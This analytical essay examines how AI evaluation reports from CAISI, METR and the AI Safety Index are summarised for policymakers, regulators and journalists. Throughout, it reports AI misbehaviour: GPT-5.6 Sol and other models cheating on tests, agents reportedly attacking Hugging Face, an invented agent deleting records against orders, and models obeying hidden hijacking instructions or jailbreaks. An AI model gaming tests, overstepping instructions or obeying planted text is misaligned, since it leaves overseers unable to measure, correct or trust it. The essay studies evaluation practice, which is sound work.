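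CAISI's 21-page report puts the findings on the second page and most of the methods in an appendix. Each chapter opens with CAISI's overall assessment, followed by its results and the developer's claims, if any. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Directly below that claim, CAISI notes that the model scored significantly lower than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI built. This layout lets an official who has already heard Z.ai's claim quickly find where CAISI disagrees.

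### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Department of Commerce. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, so its first big report of this kind compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

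| Subject | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model and DeepSeek V3.1 | The American model led on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Cost | One American model and DeepSeek's best | The American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacking (hidden instructions that divert an AI agent from its task) | DeepSeek's most secure model and leading American models | DeepSeek's was 12 times as likely to obey |
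| Jailbreaking (prompts that get a model past its refusals) | DeepSeek's most secure model and American models | DeepSeek's responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, the American ones to 8% |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek and American models | DeepSeek's repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading ones |

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mini was the American model that won on cost. A different American model won on ability. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a reader who sees that DeepSeek lags "in performance, cost, security and adoption" could easily imagine one American product that is both much better and cheaper.

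The hijacking result is harder to use than the jailbreaking result, because CAISI's announcement gives only a ratio. Twelve times as often would be 6% if American agents obeyed malicious instructions 0.5% of the time, but 60% if they obeyed them 5% of the time. A department might accept a 6% risk with extra monitoring but refuse a 60% risk.

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, drew much broader conclusions in the same announcement. He said that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested no French or Canadian models, so its results can't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. Lutnick also described the evaluation as "American vs. adversary AI". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the "adversary AI" label to the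 report itself. A reader who dislikes the label may well discount the report's measurements.

Supporters used the report immediately. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Axios he hoped it would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies said the report confirmed that Chinese models were easier to subvert and spreading fast, "like Huawei on steroids".

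*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Hartford, is the angriest criticism and calls the report a political hit piece. Hartford develops models without refusals, so he has a stake in the argument. His best point is that using DeepSeek's app sends data to China, but running the downloaded model on a user's own computer does not. Banning the app therefore requires different evidence from banning the weights. He also points out that CAISI showed no hidden spying mechanism in the weights, though CAISI didn't claim in its announcement to have found one.

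Hartford is only partly right that CAISI left out other open models. It omitted Meta's Llama and Mistral but included gpt-oss, which also has public weights. Testing more open models would have helped show whether the weak safeguards were specific to DeepSeek or common among open models. He also objects that outsiders can't check the private benchmarks, which is a real drawback of keeping questions out of training data.

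The jailbreaking gap is so large that different questions probably wouldn't have reversed it. Its importance depends on the decision being made. A criminal can remove an open model's refusals, so the 94% and 8% figures are little help in judging the worst case. But they matter a good deal to a company that wants to use DeepSeek in a customer service chatbot.

By November 2026, two Republican House committee chairmen wanted to go much further than LaHood's bill and keep all Chinese models out of federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. CAISI's hijacking result for DeepSeek is poor support for a ban on all Chinese models. In CAISI's tests the following summer, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, though it resisted tailored attacks less well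 than the closed American models did. The chairmen also argued that the United States was becoming dependent on Chinese models and that some Chinese developers had copied American ones, but a benchmark can't settle either question.

### How far behind is China?

Officials like to have the gap between countries in months. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) announced that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. To get there, it treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

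p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 13, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

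DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks put V4 level with models that were only two months old. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones where V4 did badly after seeing the results. But the set still determines the answer. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attribute the large gap to three benchmarks:

- CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, where CAISI ran V4 on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest;
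- PortBench, CAISI's private software test;
- ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard.

CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight. Of the nine benchmarks in its results table for V4, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are each the only one in their area, so each counts for a fifth of the total. PortBench shares its area with one other benchmark and counts for a tenth. Together, these three benchmarks make up half the total weight. V4 nearly matched the best models in mathematics, but the three mathematics benchmarks together count for only a fifth.

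CAISI's weights are partly defensible. The mathematics tests were too easy to separate the models (V4 scored 96 or 97% on all three), and a government has good reason to care about hacking, but it is less clear why abstract puzzles should count as much as cyberattacks. Brand and Lambert note that the research group Epoch AI, which uses a similar method with other benchmarks, found a gap of roughly three to seven months. They think both measurements are incomplete because neither tests models with the software they work best with. Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

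The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts the widening gap CAISI found with the fairly steady gap on an independent index, and says CAISI probably has a political agenda. It may, but the same evaluation includes a finding that didn't suit Lutnick's message. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI chose for comparison. The September 2025 finding that DeepSeek cost more no longer held seven months later.

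Estimates of the gap also go out of date quickly. In its July assessment, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with an American model from about six months earlier overall, and with one from about four months earlier in cyber ability. CAISI had changed its benchmarks since May, so the apparent two-month gain since then may not mean that China had caught up by that much. For example, the table for GLM-5.2 does not include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done poorly. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that tighter American rules on renting chips and better defences against copying might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

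How much this matters depends on what the official has to decide. The difference between four months and eight is crucial for planning how quickly hospitals and power companies must repair their software before a dangerous ability becomes free to download, but it hardly affects whether civil servants should have DeepSeek on their phones.

AISI's July 2026 study of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber tests was about the first kind of decision. According to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, AISI warned that attackers could use open models to find and exploit software flaws before organisations had fixed them. The Swedish site presents the study mainly as a race in which Chinese developers are catching up with American ones. The two descriptions overlap because many of the best open models are Chinese, but they suggest different policies. For example, keeping Chinese models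 off government computers wouldn't stop criminals from downloading them.

### Does the uncertainty survive?

Researchers worry that writing for policy staff means leaving out uncertainty, and sometimes it does. CAISI gives V4's ability as 800 points, plus or minus 28, but gives no range for its headline figure of eight months, which is the figure officials will remember.

The GLM-5.2 assessment shows how a report can keep its caveats from getting lost when it is quoted or shortened. CAISI's main finding is that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable" model with public weights when it was released. Because the confidence, comparison group and date are all in that sentence, anyone who quotes it in full includes them. If CAISI had put them in a second sentence, a busy adviser could have left them out without noticing. The short web version from NIST (2026) also keeps the warning that people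 who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

A summary can also be too cautious. In the chapter on hijacking, CAISI writes that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open models. In the summary, it writes that the model "appears potentially more robust", though this claim also covers jailbreaking and compares only Chinese open models. An official would struggle to tell what probability "appears potentially" stands for, or what to do about it.

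"Probably" means different things to different people. American intelligence analysts use it to mean a likelihood of 55 to 80%, and British analysts have a similar scale. CAISI's assessment doesn't attach numbers to the word. An evaluator could adopt one of these scales, which many officials already know, and print it on the first page.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 has to express the same uncertainty in all three of its versions. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to it. They reviewed existing research instead of testing models, and made no policy recommendations. The full text runs to over 200 pages, so they also published an extended summary for policymakers and a much shorter executive summary.

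The short version reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Shortening "couldn't rule out" can easily distort this finding. "AI helps novices build biological weapons" goes beyond the evidence, and "there is no proof that AI helps novices" would make the companies' precautions look foolish. From the original wording, an official can learn both that the question is open and that the companies thought it serious enough to act.

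The International AI Safety Report describes officials as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can lead to useless rules and waiting for proof can leave people unprotected. An evaluator can't remove the dilemma, but it can say what new evidence would change its conclusion and when that evidence is likely to arrive. Bengio's team published two shorter updates to the report in autumn 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. CAISI's findings about China would benefit from a similar measure, such as a note that the estimate should be checked again after the next major release.

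### Readers who enforce a rule

Policy staff can act on a finding that is probably true, but a regulator who wants to fine a company has to show that it broke a particular duty. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every model before staff use it, and an evaluator finds that it tested one model three weeks after staff began using it. For policy staff, the evaluator might write that employees used a powerful model for three weeks before anyone checked it for dangerous abilities. The word "powerful" doesn't help the regulator's lawyers unless the law defines it. They need the exact wording of the promise when internal use began, the date use began, the date of the test, and records that prove all of it.

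California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An evaluator's finding that a model "provides meaningful help to attackers" doesn't show whether the model poses a risk of that size.

The laws also differ in whether they require an outside evaluation at all:

| Rule | Is outside evaluation required? | Who receives the result? | What does the public see? |
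|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories' riskiest models, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office | Summaries, where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk |
| California's SB 53 | No, but large developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators | Anyone, through the developer's published report | The developer's framework and its report on each new frontier model, with redactions |
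| New York's RAISE Act | No | A new state office oversees developers | Developers' documents, much as in California |

The EU's Code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the signatory has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model. This includes any outside evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality allows, or an explanation of why no outside evaluator took part. The AI Office may therefore read a good deal that the public never sees.

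SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but it seems a developer could comply by stating that no outside evaluator was involved. If one was, California learns of the findings mainly through the developer's summary, unless the evaluator publishes its own report. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but the public can't request these summaries. SB 53 has a useful rule on redactions, though it covers only the developer's own documents. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. METR and Redwood had no right to tell readers even that much about their July pilot at OpenAI.

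New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow SB 53 closely, and it puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks.

A legal duty to submit outside findings would give regulators more of them, but it could also make such findings harder to obtain. Employees may say less to an evaluator whose notes could lead to a fine, and a company that chooses its own evaluator may prefer a lenient one. The EU's AI Act partly addresses the problem of lenient evaluators by letting the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access to the model. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

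## Writing for journalists and the public

A journalist often has an afternoon to read a report that a regulator's lawyers may study for weeks, and most of the public will see only the headline. For these readers, an evaluator needs to state one finding in a single sentence, give a comparison that shows its scale, and say plainly what nobody tested. If the evaluator doesn't write that sentence, a journalist will, and may reasonably choose the most striking result.

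Nearly all readers understand letter grades without explanation, but they can easily lose track of what a grade measures. Fortune reported in the headline of Kulp's *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (2025), an article about the winter edition of the AI Safety Index, that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI got "some of the worst grades possible on an existential safety index". Existential safety is only one of the Index's six domains, and all three companies got a D overall.

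A named incident can make an abstract category concrete. In the summer 2026 Index, the reviewers mention a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) is a newsletter article built around that link. Krishan kept "reportedly" in the headline and told readers that Anthropic's chief executive didn't know how the system had been used. But the article's framing gives little sense of proportion. Military use is one of 37 indicators, and Anthropic got a B-, the best grade of any company, in the domain that includes it. The reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had also sought defence partnerships. A reader who remembers only the strike could easily think the other companies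 had avoided military work.

### The Index in 120 pages and in two

The full summer edition of the Index has more than 120 pages, and the Future of Life Institute also published a two-page summary. The table shows whether seven caveats from the full edition also appear in the summary and in two press articles. The articles are the Axios story from July and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), an August piece for business readers.

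| Caveat in the full edition | Two-page summary | Axios | eWeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence stops at 3 June 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Five of nine companies answered the survey | Not in the text | Yes | No count |
| The Institute couldn't verify the companies' claims | No | No | Partly: "not results from an independent production audit" |
| The evidence on current harms probably understates them | No | No | No |
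| Reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments | No | Yes, and more bluntly | No |
| Reviewers chose their own weights within each domain | No | No | No |
| Two indicators and one reviewer are new | No | No | No |

None of the seven appears in the text of the summary, though its scorecard has a row for survey responses. An Axios article of roughly the same length included two of them. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the cut-off date takes only one line. The Institute included that date on the Index's web page, and the summary lists every reviewer's job title.

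The cut-off date mattered almost immediately. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the month on the summary's cover, so anyone who read the summary that autumn could have assumed that OpenAI's C grade took the attack into account.

Shortening the text also changed individual findings. In the full edition, the Institute writes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause development near certain danger levels, some of them citing what competitors might do. In the summary, it removed the part about competitors and added that industry leaders had retreated "despite calling publicly for a pause", which makes them sound hypocritical. The introduction to the full edition explains that those calls were also conditional, requiring companies in several countries to stop at once under verifiable terms. It attributes the calls to Anthropic, OpenAI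 and the head of Google DeepMind, but a reader of the summary would think Meta had made them too.

Public radio coverage changed the finding again. The web introduction to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) says the companies had "quietly backed away" from some protocols, although the companies had published their revised frameworks. eWeek kept the detail about competitors.

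In the summary, the Future of Life Institute says it wants to make companies' practices comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Rankings, arrows and failing grades suit that aim. Qualifications make a failing grade less embarrassing, so an organisation that wants to apply pressure has a reason to leave them out. In the same paragraph, the Institute calls the Index "impartial". It can want companies to improve and still grade them fairly, but readers should look for the caveats elsewhere.

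The aim of increasing pressure doesn't explain every omission. If that had been the Institute's only aim, it would have kept the warning that its evidence probably understates the harm. It probably dropped some of the caveats just to cut 120 pages down to two. Leaving them out can also weaken the pressure, because a company that finds a missing caveat has an easy reason to dismiss its grade.

The full edition, the summary and the web page all say that no company "exceeds C-" for existential safety, although the best grade in that domain is a D+. The statement is true, but a journalist who copies it will make the leading companies look slightly better than the reviewers judged them to be.

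### GPT-5.6 Sol in the headlines

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to turn into a headline, because the result depended on how METR scored the runs where the model cheated. The table compares METR's post (2026) with two articles, The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). A harness is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task.

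| METR's post | The Decoder | eWeek |
|---|---|---|
| The detected cheating rate was higher than for any public model METR had tested on this harness | Headline: "more than any model before it"; article: the highest among "all publicly tested models" | Kept in full; the headline is about scoring rules |
| Prompts and task wording can affect the rate | Omitted | Kept |
| Three estimates of the time horizon: 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours | Two, without the 71 hours | All three |
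| Two confidence intervals | Neither | One |
| None of the estimates is robust | Kept | Kept |
| METR's view of the model's ability relied partly on scores from OpenAI | Gives the view but not the source | Kept |
| OpenAI had to approve the post | Omitted | Omitted |

The Decoder's headline covers every model ever made, while METR's claim was much narrower. A headline with all of METR's conditions would be unreadable, but "METR catches GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more than other models it tested" would have been short enough.

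The Decoder's article makes two other changes that are easier to miss. In a subheading, The Decoder claims that Claude Mythos Preview "still leads", and it compares that model's time horizon of at least 16 hours with GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Mythos Preview is clearly ahead only if cheating counts as failure, and METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The Decoder also reports that METR praised OpenAI for catching the cheating and sharing it openly. But METR caught the cheating in its own test, and it praised OpenAI for noticing incidents inside the company and telling METR about them, which is different from telling the public.

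METR put the notice about OpenAI's approval at the top of its post, but neither outlet repeated it. Evidently, journalists may leave out even a prominent caveat if they can write the story without it.

Other coverage shows that a short account can be lively or complete and still be accurate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares METR's problem to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. Those readings differ by a factor of about 23, close to the factor of 24 between METR's lowest and highest estimates. R&D World fitted all three estimates, the very wide interval around the 71-hour estimate and METR's disclaimer into one paragraph.

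METR could have offered journalists something like this:

"We caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating so often that we couldn't reliably measure how capable it is. We detected cheating more often than in any other public model we've tested with the same software. We didn't test how often it cheats in everyday use. OpenAI had to approve this statement."

It describes a finding, a comparison and a gap in the testing in fewer than 60 words. A journalist could still cut the last sentence, but would have to do so deliberately.

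### How METR's chart became a forecast

METR's time-horizon chart has reached far more people than most evaluation reports. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article that ran in The Star, describes investors studying the chart for signs of a slowdown and repeats the half-joke that the chart is holding up the global stock market.

The chart comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reports that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's researchers extrapolated the trend and wrote that, if the results carried over to real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many people took this as confirmation that artificial general intelligence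 (AGI), meaning AI that could replace most workers, would arrive within five years.

They had overlooked the words "if" and "software". METR's tasks were also unusually tidy. METR rated its longer tasks for messiness on a scale from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that social media posts had extended the result to tasks in general, which METR's paper didn't claim. The paper's 2025 title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, may have contributed to the confusion, since the word "Software" was added only later.

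Journalists often misstate or omit other parts of the definition. The New York Times article describes tasks that an agent can complete "reliably", but the chart's main measure is a 50% success rate. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* explains the difference. An agent that succeeds half the time can be extremely valuable to someone who checks its work and discards the failures, but disastrous if its output goes straight to customers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* omits both the 50% success rate and the fact that METR measures a task's length by how long the task takes humans.

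Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original doubling time as four months instead of seven. The effect of this error grows with every doubling. The best model on the original chart had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Getting from there to a working month of 167 hours requires about 7.6 doublings, which would take four and a half years at seven months each, but two and a half years at four months each.

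METR now corrects common misreadings on the chart's web page. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of solving each two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

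In a January 2026 note published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors listed cases where the software result doesn't carry over. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The published figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He still stood by the long-run trend and its extrapolation to month-long tasks in 2030. METR had therefore made a forecast about software tasks, which its readers mistakenly extended to nearly all work.

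Even the chart's vertical axis can mislead. A move from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the first move is much easier. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A straight line on the chart therefore doesn't mean that models overcame equal amounts of difficulty each year.

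In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects mainly to using METR's chart to project how AI will perform on real work. He cites data from inside OpenAI, where the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than such projections implied. His title overstates this evidence, which could be correct even if METR had measured its own tasks perfectly.

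METR's newest update makes the limits easier to report. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, use the rest of their long title to warn that measurement is becoming more difficult. METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one of them, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America got the doubling time wrong, but reported in its headline that models "lag on judgment". It could report this because METR had tested judgement, whereas in 2025 METR had only warned that its tasks left judgement out.

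METR's November study of Anthropic also led to a forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi suggests that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less than a year away, though he calls this a "naive extrapolation". He also mentions the redactions and gives METR's range for the speed-up, but someone who reads only the title sees the year and not the range.

### Are simple ratings worth the loss?

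Few people who want to compare nine AI companies will read 120 pages, so a grade gives them a place to start. A newspaper can also print a ranking, and companies may care where they rank. The Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". This is weak evidence that the Index influences companies, because Tegmark has an interest in its success and discussions don't necessarily change what a company does.

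One problem with numerical scores is false precision. The Index ranks Z.ai above Alibaba Cloud on a difference of 0.01. The letter grades are less misleading here, because both companies got a D-.

Evaluators can also publish separate percentages without combining them into a grade. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Readers can learn more about what the evaluator measured from percentages than from a grade, but not necessarily how well the evaluator measured it. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 runs would be 4%, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times, but iAfrica doesn't say how many.

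Reporting percentages doesn't prevent misleading headlines. iAfrica's headline described open models as "faring worst". That matches the results of the test of hidden malicious instructions, where attackers compromised an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, cheated 62.8% of the time.

Some evaluators may leave out ranges because they fear that readers will stop trusting the number. In 2020, the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, with 5,780 participants in total, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, some with a numerical range, some with a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain, and some with neither. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the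 uncertainty was verbal. The experiments didn't include AI ratings, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that an evaluator would lose little trust by printing "C, with reviewers ranging from D to B".

It is harder to prevent companies from raising their grades without improving safety. On the Index's web page, the Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some would take real effort, such as preventing OpenAI's leadership from overriding its safety advisory group. But a company could follow the advice to publish a full safety framework without changing its practices. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no framework, yet they received some credit in that domain for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic.

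METR charts AI systems' time horizons partly because a system that can do long research tasks by itself could be dangerous. But The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores. Developers can train models on any task that a computer can grade, which includes most tasks of the kind METR uses. A company that trains for a higher score may therefore be strengthening the ability that METR wanted to warn people about.

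## Judging how far a report was shaped by its readers and its sources

The people who write a report know what they left out, who asked for changes and who paid for the work. Everyone else has to work backwards from the text. A reader without special access can still find out a good deal in five steps:

1. List the main claims, and note which model version, dates and safeguards each one covers.
2. Trace each claim to its source: the developer's documents, an expert's opinion, records or staff inside the company, or a test the evaluator ran.
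3. Find out who could have removed evidence, and whether the evaluator was free to say that something was missing.
4. Find out who pays the evaluator, and what else it gets from the developer.
5. Imagine a reader with a different decision to make, and ask what that person would have needed.

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol makes a good test case for the second and third steps, because METR disclosed so much about how it reached its conclusions:

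| METR's claim | Main source | OpenAI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software | METR's own test | Had to approve the text |
| The model was not significantly beyond the state of the art | Scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend | Supplied some of the evidence and had to approve the text |
| OpenAI would probably notice worse misbehaviour | Incidents that OpenAI told METR about | Chose which incidents to report and had to approve the text |

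The post's reassuring claims depend most on OpenAI. Its claim about cheating is the best supported, partly because OpenAI had the least reason to like it. OpenAI had to approve the post and could have held back unwelcome findings, so an unwelcome finding that was published is better evidence than a welcome one. The approval requirement is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the whole post.

The dates in the first step matter because a correct finding can become out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each one, so that it lapses automatically when an assumption stops being true. Few evaluators do this yet, so readers have to check whether the developer has changed the model or its safeguards since the evaluation.

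The fifth step often reveals a gap that nobody tried to hide. METR's summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5 concerns whether the model could speed up AI research. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR says it did not assess whether the model follows its intended goals and constraints. That limit is sensible for a reader worried about runaway research, but someone deciding whether to let Claude manage their email needs the assessment that METR left out.

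### Changing the form or changing the conclusion

An evaluator has to write differently for different readers, and that alone is no reason for suspicion. Suppose an evaluator finds that an AI agent deleted records against its instructions in 9 of 60 runs. Here are three invented ways to report this:

- To the developer: "The agent deleted the audit log in 9 of 60 runs, each time after the disk filled up."
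- To the public: "In about one run in seven, the agent deleted records that it had orders to keep."
- To the public, after the developer has commented: "The agent kept its records in the great majority of runs, with rare exceptions under unusual conditions."

The second sentence leaves out the full disk, a detail an engineer needs but most people don't. In the third, the evaluator has changed the conclusion to please the developer. Nothing in it is clearly false, since 51 out of 60 is a great majority, but many people would take "rare" to mean one run in a hundred, and full disks aren't unusual.

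One test of a summary is to show someone only that version and ask them to guess the reported figure, or to say what they would do about the finding. If their answer is very different from what the full report supports, the summary has changed the meaning as well as the wording. Readers can run this test themselves when an evaluator publishes both versions. The summary of the AI Safety Index fails on at least one point, because it suggests that Meta had called for a pause in AI development.

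Emphasis is harder to judge. METR and Redwood changed the emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI, and say the changes didn't affect their findings. They may well be right, but nobody can check without the earlier draft. An evaluator could write down its conclusions before the developer sees anything, then publish a list of later changes with the reasons. To do this, it would need to control its own files. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses what agreements with embedded evaluators should contain, warns that if the developer has too much control over an evaluator's notes and records, this could undermine the assessment's independence, or at least its credibility.

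An evaluator might want to please its donors as well as developers. METR asked its supporters for donations in the progress report that described its research in autumn 2025, and people who fear AI may give more after an alarming result. METR's conclusion that the risk from automated research at Anthropic was very low is some evidence that it doesn't simply write for its donors. A reader should still check for bias toward alarming results, as well as the more obvious bias toward developers.

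### What silence is worth

If outsiders have examined a model and no warning has appeared, how reassuring that is depends on whether a warning would have reached the public.

Let p be the probability, before any evaluation, that a model has a serious problem, and let d be the chance that the public would hear about such a problem. If nobody publishes a warning, the probability of a problem becomes

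p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The formula is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary models. If p is 0.2, then 200 of them have a serious problem and 800 don't. With d at 0.9, the public hears about 180 of the 200, which leaves 20 problem models among the 820 without a warning, or about 2%. With d at 0.3, the public hears about 60, which leaves 140 among 940, or about 15%, so a reader who started at 20% should be only somewhat less worried. If the developer could and would block every warning, d would be 0 and the reader would learn nothing from silence.

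The formula assumes that silence is certain when there is no problem. That is reasonable if "silence" means that nobody has published a warning, and evaluators seldom raise false alarms, but not if it means that no report has appeared at all, because developers and evaluators usually like to publish good news. If they publish a reassuring report on 80% of the 800 models without a problem, 160 of those models have no report. When d is 0.3, 140 of the models with a problem also have no report. The probability that a model with no report has a problem is then 140 out of 300, or about 47%, so a missing report is a reason to worry more.

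Readers can notice that a report is missing only if they knew about the evaluation, as they did with METR's review of Anthropic's risk report.

The value of d depends on both the evaluator's ability to find the problem and its right to publish. A test that finds half of all serious problems can't give a d above 0.5, even if the evaluator publishes everything. With d at 0.5 and p at 0.2, the remaining probability of a serious problem is about 11%. If the developer would also block half of the warnings, d falls to 0.25.

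Evaluators also find less if staff won't talk to them. Two of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. If Balesni is right, d at OpenAI fell that week without a change to any evaluator's contract.

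The scope of an investigation matters in the same way. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may contest this. But the outsiders who investigated the attack had permission to examine only 18 days, so their report couldn't cover incidents before or after, and the omission was not evidence that none had happened.

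### Why a certifier might reveal little

The evaluators discussed so far would like to publish more than they can. An evaluator might also choose to reveal little, even if nobody stops it. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri, models this possibility. Sellers in the model know the quality of their goods, but buyers don't. A certifier can inspect a good, and it decides in advance what to charge the seller and how much to tell the buyers.

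Suppose the goods are worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally common. If the certifier reveals exact values, the seller of a low-value good gains little from an inspection and won't pay for one. The certifier earns the most by charging $25. Sellers with goods worth more than $50 pay the fee, the rest sell without an inspection, and the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller.

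Now suppose the certifier tells buyers only that it has inspected the good. If buyers assume that a seller who refuses inspection has the worst possible good, every seller wants the certificate. Certified goods sell for their average value of $50, and the certifier can charge sellers almost all of that. It earns about four times as much by revealing nothing about quality. Lizzeri found that a certifier without competitors will reveal at most whether a good meets some minimum standard, while competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

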